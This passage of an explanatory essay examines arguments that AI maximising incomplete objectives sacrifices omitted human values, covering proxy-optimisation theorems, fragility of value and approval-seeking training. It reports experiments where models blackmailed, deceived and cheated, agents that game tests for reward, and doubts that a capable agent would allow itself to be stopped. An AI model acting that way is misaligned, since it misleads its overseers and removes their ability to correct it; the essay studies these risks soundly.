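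Sotala still defends the weaker claim that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. An AI might behave well in every test and then apply what it had learned to new situations in ways people would reject. Sotala once spoke to someone high on the psychopathy spectrum who was charming and socially successful, yet had believed until a rather late age that people cried as a deliberate strategy for getting sympathy. He also suggests that many people may behave decently only because others hold them to account, and that an AI that learned decency the same way might drop it once nobody could punish it. This anecdote and conjecture do not establish how likely such a failure is, but they show that a long record of good behaviour is compatible with quite different motives.

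Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is more optimistic than Loosemore. He argues that a superintelligence might become ethical in the course of working out what its own goal is. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. Do staples count? Do clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold a sheet of paper? The machine would have to learn the details, and his argument about how it would do so runs as follows:

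1. It would learn its goal by bringing its beliefs and aims into a coherent whole.
2. A coherent plan has to treat the machine's future selves as partners in the same project.
3. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so the machine would find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
4. Looking backwards, it would find no sharp line between its past selves and the people who designed it, and would count their intentions as relevant to its goal.
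5. The designers have predecessors of their own, so the machine would end up looking for a policy that fits the goals of everyone, which is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

The fourth step of Petersen's argument seems the weakest. A daughter can understand why her parents wanted her to be a lawyer, and see herself as carrying on much of what they began, without wanting to practise law. Petersen needs the machine to adopt its designers' intentions, and the lack of a sharp line between it and them is not obviously a reason for it to do so. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also exempts machines whose goals are simple enough to specify in advance, such as making as many clips as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. He thinks "we would still be in serious trouble" with those machines.

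### Knowing a value and acting on it

Defenders of premise 2 usually reply that knowing what people value doesn't make an agent pursue it. In the formula for expected utility, what an agent knows about people belongs in P, the probabilities of outcomes, while what it pursues is in U, the scores given to those outcomes. If the factory's planner knew how much the townspeople loved their river, the river's weight in U would still be zero, and the planner might use that knowledge to time the work so that they noticed too late.

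The reply is convincing when people write the objective by hand and the machine's understanding comes later. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory might eventually learn enough economics to see that its owner had wanted profit, but it would go on making bottles because its objective depends only on the number of bottles.

The argument that knowing what the user meant is different from caring about it is less convincing for a system that developers have trained to follow intent. They reward the system when it does what the user meant and penalise it when it takes the words too literally, so its understanding of the user helps determine which behaviour they reinforce. If the training works, what the user meant is part of U. Since developers are trying to train the caring as well, a defender of premise 2 has to argue that the training will produce a mislearned goal instead.

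Developers cannot reward a system for following intent as such, only for answers that look to a person or another AI system as if they follow it. Suppose one system's goal is to do what users mean, and another's is to get its raters' approval. The raters judge 950 answers out of 1,000 correctly, but in the other 50 cases a wrong answer looks better to them than the right one. The two systems can behave identically in the 950 cases, while the approval-seeker earns more reward in the other 50. So to the extent that training distinguishes between them, it favours the approval-seeker. This doesn't prove that training will produce such a system, since following intent may be easier to learn from human text. But good behaviour where raters can judge the answers is weak evidence about behaviour where they cannot.

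### Have language models settled the matter?

Most of this debate took place before machines could interpret ordinary instructions. Language models now routinely work out which of several possible meanings a user intended, and they often ask when they cannot tell. Their training matters as well as their size. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without that training.

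Some researchers think the hard part of alignment is over. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and thought current methods would be enough. He says that models trained on human text come to understand human values "fairly innately". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, goes further, claiming that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from this text. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

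The evidence for understanding is strong. A company can now write "helpful" and "harmless" in a document and train a model on it, which works only if the model already has a fair idea of what the words mean. The genie lacked this understanding. Inherited motivation would matter even more, since it would put human values into U as well as P. But human motives include vanity and a liking for power, and if Sotala is right that many people are decent mainly because others hold them to account, an AI with a faithful copy of human motivation would not be safe with unlimited power.

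Garriga-Alonso's second argument doesn't depend on getting values right the first time. Models have improved gradually, and he does not expect any single one to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Developers can therefore fail many times and correct their mistakes. If he is right, they can repair an objective that omits something in the next version, provided they notice the omission.

Other researchers question whether current methods will work on AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger called supervising systems smarter than people the crucial problem, and said that nobody had yet seen how well current methods would handle it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,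 said that using weaker AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones had worked better than he expected, but he still thinks a lot will start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

Their case rests partly on the fact that no test on a system people can check shows what happens with one they can't. They also have some direct evidence from experiments in which models blackmailed, deceived and cheated, though these models can explain well why people object to such things. Because the researchers set out to provoke this behaviour, the results are weak evidence of how common it is. But they do show that a model can understand a value without acting on it, even when developers have trained it to be helpful.

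Training on a narrow reward can also reintroduce omissions. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent whose reward might include the number of tests its software passes. Suppose a developer takes a model that interprets requests very well and trains it further on that number alone. The model will still be able to infer that the customer wants software that works, but its reward will depend only on the tests.

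## How maximising a goal trades away what it omits

A coding agent that earns reward only for passing tests may still write software that works, because working software usually passes its tests. But an agent that maximises its score will neglect an omitted value when doing so raises that score. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model this trade-off mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Premise 3, the claim that maximising an incomplete objective sacrifices what the objective leaves out, rests largely on their result.

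### A world with limited resources

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. The rest of the set-up is as follows:

- Every attribute has a lower bound, the lowest level it can reach.
- A cost function C limits what is possible. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and raising any attribute raises the cost.
- True utility U depends on all L attributes and rises whenever any of them rises.
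- The proxy objective depends on fewer than L attributes and rises whenever one of those rises.

All the functions are continuous, so a small enough change in an attribute has only a small effect. The agent starts in a feasible state and keeps changing the world, within the feasible limits, until the proxy score is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the agent works or which route it takes.

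Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the levels of these four attributes. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four levels is capped at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

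Suppose revenue and quality start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and none can fall below 0. True utility is 16, and the squares add up to only 80, so the system can use the spare resources to raise revenue and quality to about 3.7 each. This lifts true utility to about 19.5. After that, the system can raise revenue and quality only by lowering diversity or well-being. It ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each, the other two at 0, and true utility at about 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots also show true utility rising early, levelling off and then falling. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

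### Why omitted attributes end at their lower bounds

The short proof begins by assuming that the agent has reached the highest possible proxy score while an omitted attribute, such as well-being, is still above its lower bound.

1. The agent could lower well-being slightly without changing the proxy score, which has no term for it.
2. Since every attribute costs something, this would free some resources.
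3. The agent could spend them on a little more revenue and still be within the limits.
4. The proxy score would then be higher, so it was not the highest possible after all.

The same reasoning applies to every omitted attribute, so all of them are at their lower bounds when the proxy score is at its maximum. Stuart Russell had written that an optimiser will "often" set unconstrained variables to extreme values. In this model, the optimiser always sets the omitted attributes to their bad extreme.

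The proof doesn't depend on how much people value well-being. Neth points out that it also doesn't require true utility to rise with every attribute, so it covers proxies that merely correlate with what people want. Suppose people care only about x, and the agent maximises y because the two have usually risen together. If x uses resources that could produce y, the agent will drive x to its minimum. This may explain why correlations that hold in ordinary conditions disappear when someone optimises for one of the variables.

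The theorem describes the agent's end state but not how long the agent takes to reach it. It also doesn't show that the end state is bad. Neth gives an example where it isn't. True utility is x + 2y, the two attributes can add up to at most 5, and the proxy is y alone. The agent drives x to its minimum, but every unit it moves from x to y adds one to true utility, so people would have made the same choice.

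### How bad the loss can be

To find out when maximising a proxy must end badly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduce a condition about *compact* sets. A set of states is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. They require that for every level of utility u, the set

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

is compact. Anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction will then reach a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. The set ignores the lower bounds on the attributes, a detail that Neth's criticism turns on.

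Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is roughly the true utility that people gain per unit of resources spent on attribute i. The condition holds if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to cost, if its marginal cost never falls below some positive amount, and if its sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. In the recommendation system, the latest gain in revenue would then be worth less and less, while the diversity that paid for it would be worth at least as much as before.

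Their main theorem is that the condition holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy is *arbitrarily costly*. This means that utility will end up at or below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem does not imply that every such agent does unlimited harm.

The proof that the condition has this effect resembles the earlier one. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least u. If the omitted attribute is above its lower bound in that state, the agent can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. An agent that keeps raising the proxy score until it can rise no further will therefore also end up below u.

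### Happiness and beauty

Neth tests the theorem on a smaller example. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and a state is feasible only if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of either attribute therefore takes twice as much to produce as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 units of each, which gives a true utility of about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises x alone.

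If the world starts at (3, 3), the agent could take this route:

| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Resources used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 16 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 20 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The proxy score rises at every step, while true utility rises once and then falls to about 4.25. In the last step the agent gives up one unit of beauty to gain about 0.08 of happiness. The loss is arbitrary in the sense that its size depends on how far beauty can fall. If beauty could fall to −100, the agent would gain only another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would end at about −95.7.

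Now suppose the world starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4. The agent ends in the same corner, with a true utility of about 4.25, so people are slightly better off than if they had never switched it on.

Neth concludes that compactness is too weak a condition. It holds in both cases, but true utility falls in only one. In the other, the lower bound on beauty stops the agent before it can do worse. The theorem shows that maximising a proxy would be terrible if the omitted attributes could fall far enough, but it does not establish whether they can.

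He also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. Suppose true utility is

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which always lies between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its place in the ranking, the best is still about (3.32, 3.32), and the agent still goes to the corner. But compactness fails, because utility never drops below 0 however far beauty falls. A condition that is meant to explain why proxies fail should cover this case, since there may well be a limit to how bad things can get.

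### Neth's alternative

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The agent drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, so it cannot reach any of these states. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed sum. The proxy represents only some of these people, and a fair bargain would not leave all the others with nothing.

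The *Actual Balance* condition holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. It holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a utility above 4.25. It does not hold at (2, 2). When the condition holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

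The two conditions correspond to two measures of loss. Neth calls the loss compared with the best feasible state the *ideal proxy loss*. In the example it is about 2.4 units, and it would be worth giving up as much as that to find out what true utility is and maximise it directly. The *actual proxy loss* is measured from the starting point. It is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

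Actual Balance is a better foundation for premise 3 than compactness because it explains the cases that compactness gets wrong and requires only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete. But it implies only that the final state is worse than the present one, possibly by only a little. With the utility function that lies between 0 and 1, utility falls from about 0.998 at (3, 3) to about 0.986. Premise 4, that the loss is catastrophic, therefore needs a separate argument.

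Actual Balance is also less secure for a very capable agent. The example fixes resources at 20, but if the agent could raise them above 65, it could produce more than 6 units of happiness with no beauty, and true utility would be higher than at (3, 3). People would have lost one of the two things they cared about and still be better off by their own standard. Anyone who finds this absurd probably denies that true utility is a simple sum, and believes that no amount of happiness could make up for a world without beauty. The forecast of disaster then depends on how far one human value can replace another, which the theorems do not establish.

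### Stopping in time

Neth thinks these results put anyone who wants to maximise a utility function in a dilemma. A function broad enough to capture what people value is too complicated to write down, and one narrow enough to write down is a proxy that will eventually fail. He applies this argument to AI, cost-benefit analysis, and policies that aim only to raise GDP.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the omitted attributes constant, or letting people replace the proxy as the world changes. Neth objects that people would need to measure every attribute, including those they omitted because they could not measure them. Using several proxies at once helps, but all of them may miss the same attribute.

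His more modest suggestion is "chill optimization", in which people give the agent the best proxy they can construct and watch whether things in general are getting better or worse. If they are getting worse, people stop the agent, look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. On the route from (3, 3), they would stop the agent just after it had used up the spare resources, at a true utility of about 6.58 out of a possible 6.64.

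That result makes the method look better than it is, because Neth's example has no delays and no outside events. In practice, harm may appear long after the decision that caused it. A natural disaster may lower true utility while the agent is doing good, or unrelated events may raise it while the agent is doing harm. True utility may also start falling as soon as the agent starts work. The method also assumes that a capable agent would let people stop it, which the defenders of premise 6 doubt.

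### Doubts about the assumptions

Four anonymous reviewers assessed *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. None found an error in the proofs, but they had doubts about the model's assumptions. One wrote that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work", and that a hasty reader might think the theorems achieved more than they do. In this reviewer's paraphrase, an optimal agent will go as far as it can in one direction if doing so always makes more utility available in other directions. Another thought it obvious that someone could construct examples in which an incomplete objective leads to large losses.

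Both comments are fair, but they affect some assumptions more than others. The first theorem does not assume that true utility rises with every attribute, so it still holds if people want only a moderate amount of something. It does assume that the proxy rewards increases in its own attributes without limit, and that every omitted attribute uses up resources. Most of the conclusion follows from these two assumptions, so the dispute over premise 3 is about whether they are true of the world.

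A third reviewer noted that one proposed remedy requires people to know which attributes matter most to them at each moment. To calculate that, they would need the true utility function, and if they had it, they could give it to the agent directly.

The fourth reviewer rejected the whole set-up, arguing that engineers design AI for specific, limited tasks and test each objective before they rely on it. That described most AI in 2020 reasonably well, but it fits less well now that companies sell general-purpose agents. This reviewer also doubted that a single number could represent human preferences. Neth's version partly meets that objection, because Actual Balance needs only a ranking. Two of the four reviewers raised their scores after reading the reply to their comments, one because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell planned to simplify the model and the other because they proposed to relate it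 to nearer-term problems.

### Wrong weights instead of missing ones

The theorems are about attributes with no weight at all. Neth's example can also show what happens if the agent gives beauty some weight, but too little. Suppose it maximises x + wy, where the correct value of w is 1:

| Weight on beauty (w) | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
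| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on beauty reduces people's utility by less than 3%, so a mildly wrong weight is much safer here than omitting beauty. But a weight that is far too low, below 1/19 (about 0.053), eliminates beauty as completely as omitting it would.

Cross and colleagues prove a general result about proxies that include every attribute and always reward more of each. An agent maximising such a proxy ends in a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Economists call the set of these states the *Pareto frontier*. Some such proxy will drive true utility down to a given level if and only if the frontier includes a state with utility that low. In Neth's example, the worst state on the frontier is a corner with a utility of 4.25, and a designer who knows only that the proxy rewards both happiness and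 beauty cannot rule out that the agent will end there.

An agent might also put some weight on what its designers really want and some on what they measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which its designers evaluate. Its weight on each aspect is

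- λr + (1 − λ)w if they evaluate it
- (1 − λ)w if they do not

where w is the aspect's true weight, r is the reward for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of its designers' purpose. Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, the agent's allocation always falls short of the ideal one, and that it never puts more effort into an unevaluated aspect than it ideally should.

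Suppose there are two aspects with w = 1, only one earns a reward, r = 1, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With ten units of effort, the ideal split is five and five, which gives a total quality of 4.47. At λ = 0.5, the agent spends eight units on the evaluated aspect and two on the other, and total quality falls to 4.24, a loss of about 5%. At λ = 0.9, the unevaluated aspect gets only about 0.1 units, and total quality falls to 3.46. The unevaluated aspect always gets some effort in this example because the first small amount of effort raises quality so steeply. Without that steep initial return, the agent may abandon the aspect entirely.

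Wang and Huang call this distortion a structural inevitability. Their proof supports calling it inevitable but does not show that it is large. They also argue that it will grow as agents get more tools, because designers would have to evaluate how each tool works with every other. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. But they count the aspects that nobody evaluates without considering how much each matters.

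### When a value is indispensable

Neth's example lets people make up for a lack of beauty with more happiness. Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, includes a model, worked out with Simon Dima, in which such a replacement is impossible. An agent goes shopping for a household, and the household's utility is

u = Σ cⱼ × ln(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the amount of good j and cⱼ is how much the household values it. A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so a household that gets none of something it values has a utility of minus infinity, however much it has of everything else.

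The best plan divides the budget in proportion to the weights, so a good with a third of the total weight gets a third of the money. An agent with wrong estimates of the weights will divide the money in proportion to those instead. If the true weights add up to 1, the household loses

loss = Σ cⱼ × ln(cⱼ / fⱼ)

where fⱼ is the share of the budget that the agent spends on good j. In information theory this formula is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another.

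With two equally valuable goods, each should get half of the budget. The household's loss depends on the share that the neglected good gets:

| Share of budget | Loss in utility |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.51 |
| 1% | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 3.91 |

The first cuts to the good's share of the household's budget add almost nothing to the loss. Once the share is small, each further tenfold cut adds about 1.15, without limit. Leaving the good out makes the loss infinite. A budget a thousand times larger would not help, because the household would still spend none of it on that good.

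That conclusion follows from the choice of a logarithm, which treats having none of a good as infinitely bad. This is reasonable for food or air, but not for goods a household can do without, such as jam. So the model shows the harm of omitting a value only when that value is indispensable. Applying it to AI requires a further argument that the values missing from an AI's objective are indispensable too.

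Heitzig and Dima also ran simulations to see whether an agent with wrong estimates should maximise at all. They drew random true weights and multiplied each by a random error to get the agent's estimates. At error level 1, about a third of the estimates were wrong by more than a factor of 2.7. They then generated random ways of dividing the budget and ranked them by estimated utility. Average true utility still rose all the way up the ranking, so choosing the top plan was the best policy. They found no sign of Goodhart's law in the sense of a point beyond which a higher estimate meant lower true utility.

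At error level 3, about a third of the estimates were wrong by more than a factor of 20. True utility in this case rose until roughly the 95th percentile of the ranking and dropped sharply above that. An agent that always chose the plan at the 95th percentile would have done better than one that always chose the top plan. The effect was stronger when there were few goods and when their true values were similar. Heitzig and Dima believe that an agent would avoid this effect if it knew how large its errors were likely to be and allowed for them.

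### What the trade depends on

The trade occurs only if the omitted value and the proxy draw on the same limited resources. In the recommendation system, true utility rose while there were resources to spare. However, spare resources do not protect an omitted value for long, because a maximiser uses them up. Lasting protection comes from keeping the agent away from the resources that the value depends on. For example, an agent that can only prove theorems on one rented computer cannot take water from a river.

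The proxy must also keep rewarding further increases. Suppose the agent in Neth's example got no credit for raising happiness above 3. At (3, 3) it would have nothing left to do, so beauty would survive, although the agent would have no reason to protect it.

Diminishing returns, like the teacher's smaller bonus, help only if the agent has another aim to weigh against the proxy. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an agent values its firm's real profit as well as a proxy score that grows logarithmically with the computing capacity it diverts from useful work. Suppose each unit of capacity spent on useful work adds 1 to such an agent's objective, and diverting b units adds 5 × ln(b). The agent will divert 5 units, whether it has 10 or 1,000.

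Finally, the omitted value must not help the agent raise the proxy. Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) applies this distinction to the outputs of AI systems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's cost function excludes the case where cutting an omitted attribute reduces how much the agent can produce of what it is maximising. Wang and Huang note that an unevaluated aspect of quality can "free-ride" on effort that the agent puts into a related one, which reduces the neglect but does not end it unless the two are perfectly correlated.

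Suppose a factory's agent can divide ten units of resources between machines and workers' health, and output is the product of the two. An agent that maximises only output will spend five on each, for an output of 25. The workers might prefer seven units of health and an output of 21, but the agent still spends on their health because output depends on it. If it can then buy robots that produce three units of output per unit of resources and need no workers, it will spend all ten units on robots, raising output to 30 and leaving nothing for the workers' health.

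## How much error in the goal is enough for disaster

When a factory's agent buys robots and stops spending on its workers' health, the workers suffer a real loss but civilisation survives, so this example doesn't establish premise 4, that the loss is catastrophic. Many defenders of the premise rely on the *fragility of value*, the claim that strongly optimising a slightly wrong version of human values yields a world of little or no value. If this is true, designers have almost no margin for error; otherwise, a roughly right objective may produce a roughly good world.

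### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He thought that losing any one of certain parts of human value would ruin everything else, though he did not claim that every omission would do so much damage.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. Suppose an AI shares every human value except the wish for variety. It works out the best experience a mind can have, then fills the universe with minds that have this experience over and over. The experience might include friendship, discovery and joy, and people would be glad to have it once. He thinks a universe that contained nothing else would have lost nearly all its value.

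A designer who remembered to include boredom in the goal would still have to describe it correctly. Yudkowsky points out in *In Praise of Boredom* that people would not want to get bored with breathing, although they repeat the same motions for decades. He groups boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the values whose loss would remove most of the future's potential worth.

A person who never got bored would probably still lead a fairly varied life, because she would get tired, run out of money and have to deal with other people. The missing value matters much more in an agent that can rearrange the world. In their classification of the forms of Goodhart's law, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call it *extremal Goodhart* when a correlation that holds in ordinary states fails in extreme ones. For example, enjoyment and variety may go together in the lives people actually lead, but the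 most enjoyable possible life might be a single moment repeated endlessly.

Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), reconstructs the argument for fragility from this idea:

1. The proxy and true utility go together in a limited range of states.
2. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger range.
3. In the larger range the correlation breaks down, so a very high proxy score is no evidence of high true utility.
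4. People should therefore expect about as much value as they would get from a state picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to them.

Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, and says its defenders need to explain much more fully when and why the correlation breaks down. The third step is the doubtful one, because a correlation can weaken without disappearing. The fourth step depends on what people value, since someone who cared only about preventing suffering might be content with a universe of rocks.

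### What counts as a small error

It is hard to say when a version of human values is only "slightly" wrong. Yudkowsky once imagined an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that was 1,000 bytes long, and claimed that its value would fall off rapidly as someone began to change it. But the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of error, because deleting a single minus sign can reverse an objective. Carlsmith cites a related point from Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples of slight differences are all rather specific, since each removes an entire value.

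Stuart Armstrong's *On the fragility of values* separates errors in the description of an objective from errors in the scores it gives. In his toy model, true utility has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and equals whichever component is lowest. The designers forget autonomy, which is 1% of the definition, so the agent maximises the lowest of the other 99 components. Because it never raises autonomy above zero, true utility is also zero.

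Yet the two functions were never close. If the other 99 components are at 1,000 and autonomy is at 0, the agent's function scores the world at 1,000 and true utility scores it at 0. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them, but reasonably robust once they are in a utility function.

To show this, he adds an error between 0 and 1 to true utility. Suppose the best possible world has a true utility of 500. The agent gives that world a score of at least 500, so it will choose another world only if it also scores at least 500. At most 1 point of that score can come from the error, so the world it chooses has a true utility of at least 499. This is true however powerful the agent is, so extreme optimisation is safe when the error is small in every state the agent could bring about.

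Readers disputed how closely the toy model resembles human values. One objected that the model's agent might refuse to multiply almost every component by a thousand because a single component would fall by 0.001%. Few people value things this way, and if more of one good can make up for less of another, forgetting a component does less harm. Another reader pointed out that an agent may produce things it isn't trying to maximise, as modern industry produces carbon dioxide. Armstrong replied that this is unusual, since industry makes only a few of all possible molecules in large quantities.

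### One wrong state

Designers cannot check an agent's score for every state of the world, so they rely on tests. Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test must be to rule out disaster. In their model, researchers train an agent until its scoring function g is similar enough to the human function f and then let it optimise the world.

They define an *optimiser* as a rule that takes an objective, a starting probability for each state, and a number k for optimisation power, and returns new probabilities. It must meet these conditions:

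- If k is 0, the probabilities stay the same.
- As k rises, the expected score under the objective never falls.
- As k rises without limit, the chance of a state scoring close to the maximum approaches certainty.
- The expected score also approaches the maximum, which follows from the previous condition when scores are bounded, as they are in all of the results below.

One such rule is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k × g(x)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This makes states with high scores more likely and the rest less likely.

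A proxy is *catastrophic* if maximising it lowers expected human value to that of the worst state as k rises without limit. This definition is demanding because it must hold for every starting distribution and every optimiser.

In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and each can go straight on or turn. Turning slows a train down, and if both turn, they crash.

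| Switches | Human score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three states out of four. If all four are equally likely at the start, a Boltzmann optimiser has this effect:

| Optimisation power (k) | Chance of a crash | Expected human score |
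|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

Cross and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in any finite world where people do not score all states equally and give no state a perfect 1. A catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows one wrong state, because it can match every human score except that of the worst state, which it scores as 1. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, so such a proxy would pass even a test that required 99.9999% agreement.

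The result is less bleak if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other, provided that human scores take at least three different values. In a world of 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least 100 states, or 10% of the total.

Part of this improvement comes from the strict definition of catastrophe. Suppose the agent's only error is to score the worst state at 1, the same as the 99 perfect states. It will then be indifferent between all 100. A Boltzmann optimiser that began with all states equally likely would end up in the worst state 1% of the time, and another optimiser might choose it every time. The proxy does not meet the definition of catastrophic, but nobody should want to use it.

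### A flaw too narrow to find

Because the real world has far too many states to list, Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, in which a state might be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both scoring functions now have no sudden jumps, and their values range from 0 to 1 and reach both. The researchers choose a tolerance α and a failure rate β. They draw a state at random from their test distribution, and an agent passes if the probability that its score differs from the human score by more than α is less than β.

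However small α and β are, and whatever people value, some catastrophic proxy passes. The proof starts with the human function and adds a thin spike that raises the agent's score to 1 at the worst state. It also needs a few other adjustments, but the spike causes the catastrophe. If the spike covers a billionth of the test distribution, a million random tests have only about one chance in a thousand of hitting it. But the agent looks for the highest score, which is at the top of the spike.

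The spike does not contradict Armstrong's result, which concerns an error that is small in every state. The spike is an error as large as the whole scale, confined to a tiny region. A high rate of agreement rules out frequent errors but not large ones, and a maximiser can seek out a single large error.

Concentrating tests on the states that testers fear most gives only limited protection. If they put every test on the single worst state, every passing agent would have to score that state correctly, but proxies that lead to states almost as bad would still pass.

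### The right attributes at the wrong rates

Rare errors seem fixable with better training. A tradeoff proxy has a different fault. It rewards everything people value, but at the wrong rates. In Cross and colleagues' restaurant example, expensive ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. At least one such objective leads the agent to serve as many meals as possible and leave customer satisfaction at zero.

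An agent can neglect satisfaction entirely even when its objective rewards it. Suppose we scale meals m and satisfaction s so that each has a maximum of 1, and the restaurant can achieve any combination with m² + s² ≤ 1. If the owner values m + s, her best result is about 0.71 of each, for a total of 1.41. An agent maximising m + 0.4s² will choose m = 1 and s = 0, which gives her a total of 1.

But an agent that gave satisfaction a constant weight, however small, would not reduce it to zero, because near zero the restaurant can raise satisfaction slightly and still serve almost as many meals. With a weight of 0.1, the agent would keep satisfaction at about 0.1. In this restaurant, an agent would neglect satisfaction completely only if it barely rewarded the first small improvements. On other frontiers, including the one in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a low constant weight is enough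 to cause complete neglect.

The owner has lost less than a third of the best possible total, which is not a disaster. If she valued m × s instead, the same result would be worth nothing to her.

Getting the list of attributes right gives some protection, because the agent always ends on the Pareto frontier. The restaurant, for example, will never end up with both no meals and no satisfaction. The agent could reach the worst feasible state only if that state were on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

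### Existence is not likelihood

Each of these theorems proves that a dangerous proxy exists among those that would pass a test, but none gives the probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the function with the spike is not particularly natural. If the test is strict, they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with what people want.

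Calculating a probability would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible scoring function. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. This doesn't rule out a spike placed exactly at the worst state, even though describing the spike takes extra information, because simplicity depends on the language of the description. The choice of language can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes. A useful estimate would require knowing which language matches a real training process.

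Errors simpler than a spike are also a concern. One short rule, "do what the raters will approve of", covers every case in which the raters are wrong, so an agent that seeks their approval does not need a separate flaw for each. This objective is natural, and its errors are exactly where raters cannot see the harm. It still might not lead to the worst possible world, or even to a bad one, so the theorems don't settle whether such errors are enough for disaster.

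### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective would take an impractically long message to specify. To support this claim, they calculate a minimum number of bits. If the objective is specified with fewer bits, a very capable agent that maximises it produces a catastrophic result on average.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the world or what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The *primordial value* is the best expected result of maximising an objective chosen with equally little information. A superintelligent robot whose goal came from an untrained network might rearrange the whole world to produce camera images that the network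 scores highly.

Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any expected result below it catastrophic. In this model, competence causes the danger, and the untrained robot is safe because it can't do anything.

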